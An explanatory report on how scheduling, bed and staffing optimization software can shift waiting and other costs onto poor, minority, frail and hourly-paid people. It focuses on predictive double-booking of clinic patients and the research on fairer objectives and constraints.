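# How scheduling, bed and staffing algorithms shift costs onto vulnerable groups

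## How scheduling, bed and staffing software distributes its costs

Clinics, hospitals, care homes and shops use software to decide when patients have appointments, who gets a bed and how many people work a shift. This software usually has two parts. The first predicts something uncertain, such as whether a patient will come, how many days a patient will spend in a hospital bed (the length of stay) or how much work a Saturday shift will bring. The second uses these predictions to choose the schedule, ranking or staffing level that scores best on a measure of efficiency, such as the doctor's idle time or the wage bill.

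Cost shifting occurs when a clinic or shop saves on a measured quantity and a particular group bears the burden through waiting, lost care or unstable hours. It can happen without anyone intending it. The groups of concern are poor patients, racial minorities, disabled and frail people, and hourly workers, who often have little capacity to absorb these losses. When a clinic visit runs forty minutes late, a salaried patient loses time, but a cashier may also lose forty minutes' pay, and a frail man who depends on a booked ride home may miss it.

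### What efficiency gives in return

Patients do gain from efficient scheduling. No-shows, which are booked appointments that patients miss without cancelling in time, waste a great deal of clinic time. In England patients missed eight million of 124.5 million outpatient appointments in a single year, at an estimated cost of £1.2 billion, according to NHS England's *NHS AI expansion to help tackle missed appointments and improve waiting times* (2024). In a six-month pilot, Mid and South Essex, a hospital trust that serves 1.2 million people, used Deep Medical's software to predict missed appointments, offer patients more convenient times and make back-up bookings. The trust saw 1,910 additional patients and prevented 377 no-shows. Since the additional patients outnumbered the prevented no-shows by about five to one, most of them presumably came from back-up bookings. NHS England gives no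 comparison with similar clinics that lacked the software, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Still, using clinic time that would otherwise be wasted can help people on the waiting list, including those who are poor or frail.

Hospital managers have similar reasons to want bed forecasts. *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations* (Pennic, 2026) describes a current product that forecasts a hospital's capacity and bottlenecks 72 hours ahead.

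### From prediction to decision

*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) describes appointment-scheduling software as having two components. A machine-learning component uses past records to estimate the probability that each patient will attend, and an optimization component uses those probabilities to build a timetable. Researchers call this arrangement "predict-then-optimize". The optimization component is often very simple. In hiring or lending, for example, it may only select the highest-scoring candidates.

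An objective function is the quantity that designers set an optimizer to minimize or maximize. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual choice for clinics, a weighted sum of all patients' waiting time and the provider's idle time and overtime, known as the schedule cost. The weights can change which schedule the optimizer picks. Suppose a clinic counts one minute of a doctor's idle time as heavily as ten minutes of a patient's waiting. A schedule with 60 minutes of waiting and 10 of idle time then has a schedule cost of 160, and one with 120 minutes of waiting and no idle time has a schedule cost of 120. The optimizer picks the second, and patients wait twice as long. If the weight is five, the schedule costs are 110 and 120, and the optimizer picks the first.

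A constraint is a condition that every solution must meet, even if this worsens the objective. If a care home requires two carers on every night shift, the optimizer must discard any roster with only one, however cheap. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) gives the example of a bank whose loans cannot exceed its budget. The difference between a constraint and a term in the objective matters to anyone who wants to protect a group of patients or workers, because an optimizer can worsen one term to improve another but cannot violate a constraint.

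The schedule cost adds up everybody's waiting, so it doesn't show who waited. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, concede the same limitation in their study of aid programmes, where the objective is the sum of everyone's welfare on a scale from 0 to 1. A population with half its members at 1 and half at 0 has the same total as one with everybody at 0.5. They name two alternatives. One multiplies the welfare scores, so that a single person at 0 makes the product 0, and the other counts only the worst-off person's welfare. They kept the sum because one person's data can completely change the result of either alternative, which makes it hard to guarantee privacy.

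The costs tend to fall on the people whose costs add least to the total, which may do more harm than spreading them at random. Suppose a twenty-minute delay must fall on one of two patients, and the model gives one a 90% chance of coming and the other a 60% chance. A patient who stays away does not wait, so the expected wait is 18 minutes if the delay falls on the more reliable patient and 12 if it falls on the less reliable one. An optimizer that minimises total expected waiting will therefore give the delay to the less reliable patient. If she comes, she waits the full twenty minutes. Predictive overbooking, the practice of double-booking slots according to each patient's estimated chance of a no-show, is based partly on this calculation.

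Chen and Hooker ran a small experiment to isolate the effect of the objective. They used a German data set of 1,000 people, in which 76% of the older group and 65% of those under 35 were good credit risks. A model predicted each applicant's chance of repaying, and an optimizer then divided a fixed fund among the applicants. When it maximised the sum of expected benefits, older applicants received a larger share of what they had asked for. Chen and Hooker then kept the same predictions but replaced the sum of the benefits with the sum of their logarithms, which makes a rise from 1 to 2 count for as much as a rise from 10 to 20. Loans became more even between the age groups, although the new objective did not include age, and the overall share of approved lending fell. The loan amounts were random and the data set was small, so the size of the shift is weak evidence about real banks.

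### Calibration, AUC and proxy variables

A no-show score is a model's estimate of the probability that a patient will miss a given appointment. Research on these scores often uses two measures of quality.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of missing an appointment, about 20 of them should miss it. *Estimated no-show rate from the electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show* (Blalock, Corona and colleagues, 2026) examines the no-show score built into Epic's electronic health record software, using data from 4,658 patients with endoscopy appointments at a public hospital. The observed no-show rate rose steadily with the score but was much higher throughout. On the study's fitted line, a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to an actual rate of 29%, and a predicted 20% to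 42%. A clinic that booked ten patients with scores of 10% would expect one empty slot but have about three.

The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* reports an AUC of 0.90 for telehealth appointments from a model designed for strategic double booking, which means that the model gives a random missed appointment a higher score than a random kept one nine times in ten. A model with a high AUC can still be poorly calibrated, since halving every probability would leave the ranking unchanged. A developer who computes AUC and calibration only over all patients together cannot tell from either how the model performs for a minority of them.

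A proxy variable is an input that carries information about group membership. Postcode is the standard example, because in many cities it strongly predicts a resident's race or income. A clinic can delete postcodes from its data, but Shanklin and colleagues note that a patient's record of past no-shows also correlates with race, and that record is among the most useful inputs to a no-show model. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) points out that any variable can in principle be a proxy. Complex models can in effect reconstruct race from a combination of other inputs.

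### Three sources of harm

Harm to a vulnerable group can come from an inaccurate prediction, from an accurate prediction of an existing disadvantage, or from a burden that the software's objective leaves out. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

Inaccurate predictions often come from the data. The Framingham Heart Study, long an influential source of heart-risk estimates, recruited in one racially homogeneous Massachusetts town, and Paulus and Kent warn that its score can lead doctors to overtreat or undertreat some ethnic minorities. The endoscopy data contain a milder case. Patients who had not activated their online account missed appointments about five percentage points more often than patients with the same score who had activated theirs, so the same score meant a different risk in each group. An analyst can find such errors by testing the model on each group separately,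 and can often fix them by adding variables or using a separate model for the group.

An error in the outcome that a model is trained to predict is harder to find. Paulus and Kent describe an algorithm that selected patients for extra services. Its developers used future health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need, and Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar scores. Testing how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed this; someone had to compare the scores with the patients' health. Training the model to predict an outcome closer to actual need fixed the problem.

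In other cases the model is right. Low-income patients in the United States miss more appointments, and Black patients are disproportionately poor, so a model that gives Black patients higher no-show scores on average can be, as Shanklin and colleagues put it, "technically accurate". More data would only confirm such a score. Patients often miss appointments for mundane reasons. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* lists extenuating circumstances and barriers to access alongside patients' behaviour, and at Sheffield Children's, an English hospital trust, two major reasons were that parents had received no reminder or had no money for travel. The score does harm when an optimizer uses it to assign patients worse appointments. In the data of Samorani and colleagues, state-of-the-art scheduling makes Black patients wait about 30% longer than other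 patients. Long waits can discourage people from attending in future, as *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times* observes, and each new no-show goes into the record from which the model calculates the next score.

Some harms are left out of the calculation. A staffing program might minimise wages, subject to covering the forecast workload, with no term for a worker's cancelled shift or for the time a care-home resident waits for help to the toilet. Neither would then affect the schedule it produced, even if the forecasts were perfect. The design method that Chen and Hooker propose includes listing the stakeholders whose benefits will count. For simplicity, their loan example counts only the applicants and leaves out the bank, its stockholders and the wider community. A shop using the method could likewise count only its own benefits and leave out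 its workers.

A program can go wrong in both its predictions and the decisions it bases on them, so fixing only one may not be enough. In *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, Wang and Chen (2026) work through a stylised case in which historical data understate how much a disadvantaged group benefits from a resource. If the decision-maker keeps the flawed predictions and equalises the two groups' predicted benefits, the disadvantaged group may receive more than its true benefits justify, to the other group's detriment. If the decision-maker instead corrects the predictions and maximises total benefit, the resource goes to the advantaged group because more of its members have high benefits.

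A fairness constraint has a related weakness, because the optimizer must act before anyone can observe the true outcome. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (Osei, 2026) examines a program that guarantees two groups equal average predicted benefit. Suppose the program divides one unit of help between two people, one from each group. If the model predicts that each would gain 2 from a whole unit, an even split gives each a predicted gain of 1 and satisfies the constraint. But if one of them would actually gain only 1 from a whole unit, she gets half the other's benefit. With US Census income data, the constraint left 34.4% of the true disparity in California and 35.7% in Texas, and this remainder could not be detected from the predictions. Larger populations did not shrink the average gap in Osei's simulations either. The remaining share would surely differ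 for hospital beds or clinic slots, but any program that equalises predicted need has the same problem.

### Polar decisions

Much of medicine does not involve these conflicts. When a patient and a doctor decide whether to start a statin, both want the most accurate estimate of risk, and the patient gains nothing from a high estimate in itself. Paulus and Kent call such decisions non-polar. A decision is polar when predictions at one end of the range lead to an outcome that is better for everyone who gets it, such as a donor organ or an intensive care place that several patients could use. In other decisions, such as involuntary commitment or quarantine, everyone would rather not be selected. People have competing claims in polar decisions, since giving a place to one person means refusing another.

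Whether a no-show score is polar, and in which direction, depends on its use. In a system that gives reliable patients the convenient slots, every patient is better off with a low score. At Sheffield Children's, a high score brought help. The hospital offered paid transport to families with at least an 85% predicted chance of missing an appointment. Over 13 weeks, staff arranged taxis, bus tickets or parking for 152 of them and moved a further 129 appointments to better times. NHS England puts the gain at five additional attendances a week among the highest-risk patients, measured against a benchmark rate and without a control group. The direction is less clear in other cases, such as early discharge from hospital, which is welcome to a patient who has recovered and has someone at home but may be dangerous for one who has not recovered and has no one at home.

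An accurate model cannot settle a polar decision, because it only estimates what will happen to each patient, not whose claim is stronger. Nor can a hospital simply ask for a model that is fair by every statistical test, as Paulus and Kent show with a numerical example. Suppose 20 people in one group of 100 will have some outcome, and 30 in another group of 100 will. In both groups, a test correctly flags 80% of the people who will have the outcome and correctly clears 80% of those who will not. It flags 32 people in the first group, of whom 16 (50%) are true cases, and 38 in the second, of whom 24 (63%) are true cases. The error rates are equal, but a flag is more likely to be correct in the second group. To make flags and clearances equally reliable in both groups, the designers would have to let the test wrongly flag about 39% of the people in the second group who will not have the outcome,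 up from 20%. Unless prediction is perfect, this conflict is unavoidable when the groups' underlying rates differ.

Paulus and Kent describe two broad approaches. Developers can restrict the model's inputs to well-established causes of the outcome, leaving out race and its proxies. This rules out most of the complex models that developers now favour, and it does not correct a disadvantage that works through a genuine cause. Alternatively, developers can keep the model as it is, check who receives what, and adjust the allocation between groups. They then have to decide how large a difference is tolerable, and there is no agreed mathematical definition of fairness that settles this. Paulus and Kent would ask patients and their advocates, clinicians, payers and lawyers, as well as the people who build the models.

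## Double-booking patients who are predicted to miss appointments

Clinics often deal with no-shows as airlines do, by overbooking. They give two patients the same appointment time and expect one of them to miss it. If a clinic chooses which slots to double-book arbitrarily, both patients will sometimes come and the waiting room will be crowded. Predictive overbooking reduces that risk by using each patient's no-show score to choose who shares a slot.

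### How the software builds a schedule

Once the model has estimated each patient's chance of attending, the optimizer compares possible timetables. In principle, it considers every combination of patients who might turn up, works out how long they would wait, how long the doctor would be idle and how late the session would end, and averages these times according to how likely each combination is. The weighted total is the schedule cost:

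schedule cost = a × expected total waiting + b × expected idle time + c × expected overtime

The clinic sets the weights a, b and c. *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (2024) classes this way of assessing waits as utilitarian because it minimises a sum. Other researchers use fairness criteria based on each person's wait, for example by guaranteeing everyone a maximum wait.

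In *Appointment Scheduling with No-Shows and Overbooking*, Zacharias and Pinedo (2014) studied the utilitarian problem for patients with different no-show probabilities. For a clinic that knows its whole patient list in advance, they introduced a rule that orders patients by a single index calculated from their characteristics. For the more common case in which requests arrive gradually, they proposed a method for assigning each new caller to one of the remaining slots. Their model allows a clinic to weight one patient's waiting more heavily than another's, unlike the schedule cost above, which uses a single weight for everyone.

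Shanklin and colleagues conclude from this work that efficiency is highest when the patients least likely to attend are in the double-booked slot or the one straight after it. A shared slot causes a delay only if both patients come. Two patients who each have a 60% chance of attending will both come 36% of the time, whereas two with a 90% chance will both come 81% of the time. If both come, the session runs late until a later patient misses an appointment. Putting a likely no-show in the next slot gives the doctor the best chance of catching up before anyone else is delayed.

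### Five patients in four slots

Shanklin and colleagues illustrate the rule with five patients, A to E, who share four half-hour slots from 9:00 to 11:00, with two patients booked at 9:30. Adding attendance probabilities to their example lets us calculate the waits. Suppose that A and B each attend with probability 0.9, and C, D and E each with probability 0.6. Suppose also that everyone who comes is on time, every visit lasts exactly 30 minutes, and a coin toss determines who goes first in the shared slot.

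Of the orders with a double booking at 9:30, A, then D and E together, then C, then B has the least waiting, idle time and overtime, so it is the best whatever the weights. D and E both come 36% of the time, and one of them then waits 30 minutes, which adds 10.8 minutes to expected total waiting. If C comes too, she also waits 30 minutes, which adds 0.36 × 0.6 × 30, or 6.5 minutes. B waits only if D, E and C have all come, which adds 5.8 minutes. A never waits, so the total is 23.1 minutes.

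Patients who miss their appointments do not wait, so a fair comparison includes only those who attend. When D attends, there is a 60% chance that E does too, and then a 50% chance that D is seen second, so her average wait is 9 minutes. E's is the same, and C's is 10.8 minutes. These three less reliable patients wait 9.6 minutes on average, three times as long as A and B, who average 3.2 minutes.

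A clinic could make the two groups nearly equal by seeing C first, double-booking A and B, and then seeing D and E separately. The table compares this order with the cheapest one and with one where C goes first but D and E still share the 9:30 slot. Times are expected minutes.

| Order | Total waiting | Average wait of C, D and E when they attend | Average wait of A and B when they attend | Idle time | Overtime |
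|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D+E, C, B | 23.1 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 17.8 | 5.8 |
| C, A+B, D, E | 47.6 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| C, D+E, A, B | 29.3 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |

### Is the cheapest schedule unfair?

Double-booking A and B removes the gap between the groups but makes both groups wait longer. C, D and E wait 13.0 minutes on average, compared with 9.6 in the cheapest schedule. An unreliable patient who has to share a slot is better off sharing it with another unreliable patient, who may well not come. If the concern is how long the less reliable patients wait, and not the gap itself, the cheapest schedule is better than the equal one. This weakens the charge that efficient scheduling makes some patients wait simply to spare others. The cheapest schedule does not help every less reliable patient, though. D's average wait falls from 24.3 minutes in the equal schedule to 9 in the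 cheapest, but C's rises from zero to 10.8.

However, the equal schedule is a poor benchmark because it puts the two most reliable patients in the same slot. The order C, D+E, A, B keeps the likely no-shows together and still cuts the average wait of C, D and E to 6.0 minutes, at the expense of A and B. If a clinic used this order three days in five and the cheapest order on the other two, both groups would wait about seven and a half minutes, which is less than C, D and E wait in the cheapest schedule. Expected total waiting would be 26.8 minutes, 16% above the minimum, with a little more idle time and overtime.

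So the lowest-cost schedule is better for unreliable patients than a clumsy attempt at equality, but they still wait longer than necessary. Whether a clinic should accept 16% more waiting to prevent this depends partly on why these patients miss appointments. Many people would think it reasonable to give a worse slot to someone who books carelessly, but it is harder to defend giving one to someone who could not get time off work. The extra wait is also a badly aimed penalty for missing appointments, since patients suffer it only when they attend.

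### The 30% gap

Samorani and colleagues showed analytically that if one racial group has a higher no-show risk, a scheduler that minimises schedule cost will put patients from that group into double-booked slots, or the slots right after them, more often than other patients.

They then estimated the size of the effect with data from a large specialty clinic. The data covered about 40,000 appointments, and the clinic was on the East Coast of the United States, according to the journalist Kat Jercich in *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*. About 60% of its patients were white and 30% Black, according to Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc* (2023). The prediction model could use appointment details such as the day of the week, the patient's past no-shows, and socio-economic information such as postcode, marital status and employment.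 It predicted that Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. With the usual objective, the resulting schedules made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. Removing the socio-economic inputs narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and changing the objective worked better.

The study used real appointment records, but it calculated the waits from the optimizer's schedules instead of timing them in a waiting room. Shanklin and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original study, call the calculations "experiments". Public accounts have made this distinction less clear. *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal, reports that Black patients can face waits 30% longer "at doctors' offices and other healthcare facilities". Healthcare Brew wrote that an algorithm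 in use at the clinic had forced Black patients to wait up to 30% longer. The study supports the conditional claim that if this clinic scheduled these patients by the standard method, its Black patients would wait about 30% longer.

This is much smaller than the threefold gap in the five-patient example, where everyone in one group was less reliable than everyone in the other. In a real clinic the groups' no-show scores overlap, so many Black patients get good slots and many white patients get bad ones. The size of the gap in minutes also depends on how long other patients wait. With a 30% gap, Black patients wait 3 minutes longer if others wait 10 minutes, and 12 minutes longer if others wait 40.

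The study won its journal's best paper award in 2023, and later papers on missed appointments often cite it, but apparently no one has independently replicated it with another clinic's records. The analytical result holds without replication, since it applies wherever a clinic minimises schedule cost and one group is more likely to miss appointments. But the 30% figure needs checking at other clinics, because it could be larger or smaller where the no-show rate is different or the link between race and attendance is weaker.

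Samorani and colleagues start from the premise, quoted by Jercich, that "it is fundamentally unethical to punish black patients" for a lower predicted show rate, though they do not claim to have settled the ethics. Clinics using the standard method do not intend to punish anyone, and a defender could point out that the optimizer only minimises a total. But a patient who has come on time still waits just as long.

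### Waits measured in practice

Few researchers have measured waits in a clinic that uses predictive overbooking. Parente, Salvatore and colleagues (2018), in *Using overbooking to manage no-shows in an Italian healthcare center*, did so in the magnetic resonance ward of a large outpatient centre in southern Italy, where patients missed about 15% of appointments. Every evening, for each booking two days ahead, the ward's software multiplied a cautious estimate of the patient's no-show probability by the length of the scan, so a 30-minute scan with a 20% risk counted as six spare minutes. When the spare minutes added up to a whole scan, the software opened an extra slot next to the booking with the highest no-show probability, and the next person to ask for an appointment could have it.

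Parente and colleagues compared 112 days with overbooking and 62 days without it in the first half of 2015. Hourly revenue was 15.4% higher on the overbooked days. Waiting time rose by 6.2 minutes and staff overtime by 10 minutes, while scanner idle time fell by 9 minutes. Only the revenue change was statistically significant, and Parente and colleagues conclude that overbooking did not harm the quality of care.

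Parente and colleagues' test was too weak to establish this for waiting. Their published statistics are compatible with anything from a fall of about 30 minutes to a rise of about 40. They also report the 6.2-minute increase as 3.7%, which implies a starting figure of nearly three hours, so the measure may be a total over the day and not one patient's wait. The ward did not assign overbooked days at random. Most importantly for cost shifting, they did not break the waits down by social group, and they name patients' socio-economic conditions as information for future work. The software did put its extra bookings beside the patients most likely to miss their appointments, as the theory recommends, so any added delay probably began with those patients and the people booked into the same slots.

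Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto compared actual waits across social groups, but they did not study overbooking. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* covers about 74,000 imaging appointments between 2018 and 2021. Of the families who arrived on time, 19% waited more than an hour. The researchers linked each family's postcode to census data and found that families from poorer areas were somewhat more likely to wait that long, as were those who lived farther away. The odds ratio for household income was 0.92, where a figure below 1 means that a long wait becomes less likely as income rises.

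However, long waits were less likely for families from areas with more non-English speakers (0.88) or more single caregivers (0.93). The researchers conclude that there were inequities related to income and language, but only their results on missed appointments support this for language. Families can also differ from the average for their postcode, and the researchers tested each characteristic separately, so the link with income may reflect something else. The Toronto data show that waits can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to no-show scores, so a clinic would need measurements from before it began overbooking to know what overbooking had added.

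### Who gains from the extra appointments

Patients care about getting an appointment as well as how long they wait. In the five-patient example, a clinic that refused to double-book could book only four people, each in a separate slot, and nobody would wait. If it turned E away, it would expect 3.0 visits in the session. Booking all five raises this to 3.6 but adds 23.1 minutes of waiting. E might well accept an average wait of 9 minutes to see a doctor that day.

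Research on real and simulated clinics also finds such gains. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a comparison in which modest overbooking left less demand unmet than open access, where clinics keep slots free for people who call at short notice, but led to more overtime and waiting. In simulations by Parente and colleagues, overbooking raised hourly revenue by 2.9% when patients missed 5% of appointments and by 40% when they missed 45%. Clinics with many no-shows therefore have the most to gain, and these clinics often have many poor patients. Overbooking also causes less delay at larger sites. In the simulations, it added 6.7 minutes of waiting with one scanner but only 2.7 minutes with five interchangeable scanners.

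The people who gain from overbooking may not be the ones who bear its cost. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) points out that overbooking gives other patients timely care but does not help the patient who misses her appointment. In the Italian ward, the extra slots went to whoever asked first, about two days ahead, which probably favoured people who could rearrange their work at short notice. According to Santa Clara Magazine's *Unhealthy AI*, Samorani went on to study whether Black patients also wait longer to get an appointment. If overbooking shortened that delay for them, it would offset some of the time they lose in the waiting room.

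### Why patients miss appointments

At a Toronto hospital, families were more likely to miss an appointment if they came from areas with more single caregivers (an odds ratio of 1.36, and 1.95 for MRI scans) or more non-English speakers (1.16), and less likely if they came from higher-income areas (0.80). The researchers suggest that poorer families have less flexible work, less paid time off and more difficulty travelling to the hospital, but families who lived nearer missed more appointments. Evening appointments appeared much less likely to be missed. However, *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times*, a later study at the same hospital, reports that staff replaced the original appointment time with the time they logged the no-show, so the pattern by time of day may partly reflect when staff logged them.

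Clinics can control some causes of missed appointments. In research reported by Medical Economics (2025), a long wait between booking and visit was the strongest predictor of a missed visit, and the risk was especially high beyond 60 days. In the Italian magnetic resonance data, each additional ten days of waiting raised the odds of a no-show by about 27%. The odds were about 1.7 times as high for appointments between 8 pm and 2 am as for those in the morning, perhaps because buses and trains run less often. Patients who received a text reminder were less likely to miss their scan.

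In *What are we missing?*, Lindsay, Ellis and colleagues (2026) argue that most research on no-shows covers only such practical causes. They draw on a review of 253 documents and interviews with 61 people who had personal or professional experience of repeated missed appointments. Surveys typically offer patients answers such as "forgot" or "busy". The interviewees talked more about mistrust, stigma, earlier trauma and feeling unsafe in health services, as well as conflicting demands from employers, welfare offices and several clinics at once. Some of the same researchers had earlier analysed 550,083 general-practice records in Scotland and found that 19% of patients missed two or more appointments a year. These patients were more often poor, had more long-term illnesses and were more likely to die early.

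A patient with a high no-show score can therefore be someone who badly needs care. Lindsay and colleagues object that overbooking "actively depends on patients not attending" and makes no attempt to find out why they stay away. When a patient with a high score misses a double-booked appointment, the clinic's schedule works as planned and its staff have no immediate reason to call her. This objection would hold even if all patients waited equally long. It is not decisive, because a clinic can overbook and also call patients who miss appointments, but a manager who judges the system by idle time has little incentive to pay for the calls.

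### The feedback loop

The most serious worry about predictive overbooking is that it could cause the missed appointments it predicts. Santa Clara Magazine gives the example of an hourly worker who skips a check-up because she cannot afford the time off. The clinic records the no-show and double-books her next appointment. She comes, waits an extra hour, and loses three hours' pay instead of two. If this discourages her from coming again, her predicted risk of not showing up will rise further. Shanklin and colleagues describe such a loop, in which patients who have missed appointments find it harder or less appealing to get care in future.

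Strong evidence shows that a missed appointment raises a patient's score. Lindsay and colleagues report that past non-attendance is consistently the variable most strongly related to future non-attendance, and they question whether clinics need complex models. In the Italian model, a patient who had missed every previous examination had about four times the odds of a no-show as one who had missed none, other things being equal. The scheduling system is designed to give patients with higher scores worse slots, which necessarily have longer expected waits, although the measured increase in waiting in Italy was small and uncertain.

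The evidence that a long wait at one visit makes patients miss the next is much weaker. The later Toronto study asserts the link but did not follow families from one visit to the next to test it. An earlier paper by the same researchers cites a web survey of 5,000 patients in which time with the doctor mattered more to satisfaction than time in the waiting room. But a worker who loses an hour's pay may be satisfied with the doctor and still not come back. The effect of lead time, the number of days between booking and appointment, is better documented but is separate from the effect of waiting after arrival.

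Two effects work against the loop. Each time a patient attends, even after a long wait, her past no-show rate falls, so her score will rise over time only if waiting discourages her enough to outweigh that improvement. Overbooking may also shorten lead times by creating more appointments, and shorter lead times are associated with fewer no-shows. The net effect could differ between patients. For example, a salaried worker might benefit from an earlier appointment, while an hourly worker might give up after a long wait.

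Clinics that double-book already have most of the data needed to test whether waiting makes patients more likely to miss later appointments. Whether a patient in a shared slot has to wait depends largely on whether the other patient turns up, which has little to do with her own circumstances. Researchers could take patients with similar scores who were paired with similar partners, and compare later attendance by whether the partner turned up. If waiting does have this effect, the patients who had to wait should miss more of their next appointments, and the difference should be largest among those who lose pay.

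The loop could also run the other way if patients with high scores got help, as they did at Sheffield Children's. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* recommends using scores to offer transport, reminders or flexible times. A patient who gets a taxi after missing an appointment has a better chance of attending the next one, and her score should then fall.

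## Four ways to change the double-booking system

Clinics can keep double-booking and still narrow the waiting gap. Shanklin and colleagues treat the software's prediction and optimization components as separate places to intervene. If the predictions are accurate, they advise leaving them alone and changing how the optimizer uses them. If the predictions are poor, a clinic should start by improving them. Efforts to remove bias have largely neglected the optimization component, and Shanklin and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity in most applications.

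Samorani and colleagues used the specialty clinic's records to test two changes to each of the system's two components. The waiting gap below is how much longer Black patients wait on average than other patients, as a percentage. The loss is the increase in the usual schedule cost.

| Change | Component | Waiting gap | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard method) | | about 30% | |
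| No individual prediction | Prediction | none | 14% |
| No socio-economic inputs | Prediction | 10% | 4% |
| Race-aware objective | Optimization | not significant | about 1% |
| Race-unaware objective | Optimization | 8% | 4% |

Like the 30% figure, these results come from calculated schedules for one clinic.

### Changing the predictions

The simplest change is to drop the no-show scores and give every patient the clinic's average chance of attending. The optimizer then treats all patients alike when it fills shared slots, so the gap disappears. But it can no longer put likely no-shows together, which produced most of the efficiency gain.

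In the five-patient example, dropping the scores means drawing the order by lot. Expected total waiting then averages 33.8 minutes, 46% more than in the most efficient schedule. The average wait for C, D and E, the less reliable patients, rises from 9.6 to 10.3 minutes when they attend, and the average for A and B rises from 3.2 to 8.5. A small gap remains because the session is so short that each less reliable patient shares it with two reliable patients, while each reliable patient shares it with only one other. A clinic can therefore narrow the gap while making both groups wait longer. Shanklin and colleagues report the gap and the loss for the real clinic but not how many minutes each group waited, so its Black patients may have gained little from the change.

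A less drastic option is to keep the scores but calculate them without the socio-economic inputs. This cut the gap by two-thirds, to 10%, but the less accurate predictions raised costs by 4%.

The remaining gap comes from past no-shows, which stay in the model as a proxy variable. Suppose a patient has missed three appointments because her employer changes her shifts at short notice. Deleting her employment status removes one piece of information related to this problem, but the three missed appointments still raise her score. Black patients in the data have missed more appointments on average, so their scores remain higher. A first-time patient has no record of no-shows, so she should benefit most from the deletion.

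A developer could also remove past no-shows from the model's inputs, but they are one of the strongest predictors. The more such inputs the developer removes, the closer the clinic gets to having no individual prediction, and to the 14% loss that comes with that.

### Changing the objective

The other two changes keep the scores but change how the optimizer counts waiting. In the table, wᵢ is the expected wait of patient i, and W₁ and W₂ are the average expected waits of the two racial groups. R is the weighted idle time and overtime, which are the same in every row. The weight a has to be larger in the middle two rows because they count one average or one person's wait instead of a sum.

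| Objective | Quantity to minimise | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | a × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) + R | none |
| Race-aware | a × max(W₁, W₂) + R | none |
| Race-unaware | a × max(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) + R | none |
| Sum with a quota | a × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) + R | each group gets at least a set share of the good slots |

The race-aware objective counts only the waiting of the racial group that would wait longest on average. In the form written here, if a new order brings that group's average below the other's, the other group's waiting counts instead, so making the other group wait much longer does not improve the objective. Samorani told Healthcare Brew that the race-aware method was "by far, the most effective approach".

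A likely reason the change reduces efficiency so little is that the no-show risk scores of Black and other patients overlap. If a Black patient with a 30% risk and a white patient with a 29% risk could both take a good slot, the optimizer can give it to either with almost no loss of efficiency. A clinic with thousands of bookings has many such near-ties, and the standard method gives the better slot to the patient with the lower score each time.

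The race-unaware objective protects whichever patient would wait longest. On the clinic's records, it performed only slightly better than deleting the socio-economic inputs, and worse than the race-aware objective on both efficiency and fairness. Samorani and colleagues conclude that their race-unaware methods "fail to obtain both efficiency and fairness", while Shanklin and colleagues write that the approach largely avoids the trade-off. The results better support Samorani and colleagues, since the race-aware objective removes the gap with about a quarter of the efficiency loss. A clinic that cannot or will not use race could still use the race-unaware objective to cut its gap from 30% to 8%.

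Shanklin and colleagues describe the race-unaware objective inconsistently. In their text, it minimises the longest individual wait, but their summary table describes it as an attempt to equalise the waits of the patients at highest and lowest risk of a no-show. An optimizer could equalise those waits by making the low-risk patient wait longer, which would help nobody.

A quota limits which schedules the optimizer can choose. Shanklin and colleagues suggest that if 30% of patients are Black, the clinic could consider only schedules that give Black patients at least 20% of the good slots and other patients at least 60%. The optimizer can then assign the remaining 20% to any patients. A version that doesn't use race would reserve at least 20% of the good slots for the third of patients with the highest no-show scores. Shanklin and colleagues report no tests of either version.

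A clinic can also limit patients' waits directly. Dada, Semple and Williams (2023), in *Equitable Appointment Scheduling at a Healthcare Clinic*, call a schedule equitable if it keeps patients' expected waits below a set limit. They found that leaving a fixed interval between appointments, as many clinics do, is a poor way to achieve this. Schulz (2024) minimises total cost while meeting a waiting-time guarantee for every customer. These methods don't need data on race, but they can still leave a gap between racial groups, since a 15-minute limit allows one group to wait 14 minutes and another 2.

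### The same five patients under different measures

The choice of fairness measure can matter as much as the decision to use one. The next table lists the best order for A to E under several measures, each with two patients booked at 9:30. Times are expected minutes, and the group averages include only patients who attend.

| What the clinic minimises | Best order | Total waiting | C, D and E | A and B |
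|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total waiting | A, D+E, C, B | 23.1 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Average wait of whichever group waits longer | A, D+E, B, C | 26.4 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
| Average wait of C, D and E | C, D+E, A, B | 29.3 | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| Percentage gap between the groups | C, A+B, D, E | 47.6 | 13.0 | 13.5 |

The order C, D+E, A, B has 27% more total waiting than the cheapest schedule, and it reverses the gap, so that A and B wait 71% longer than C, D and E. A clinic might count this as a success if it wants to help C, D and E because other institutions have treated them badly, but not if it wants equal waits.

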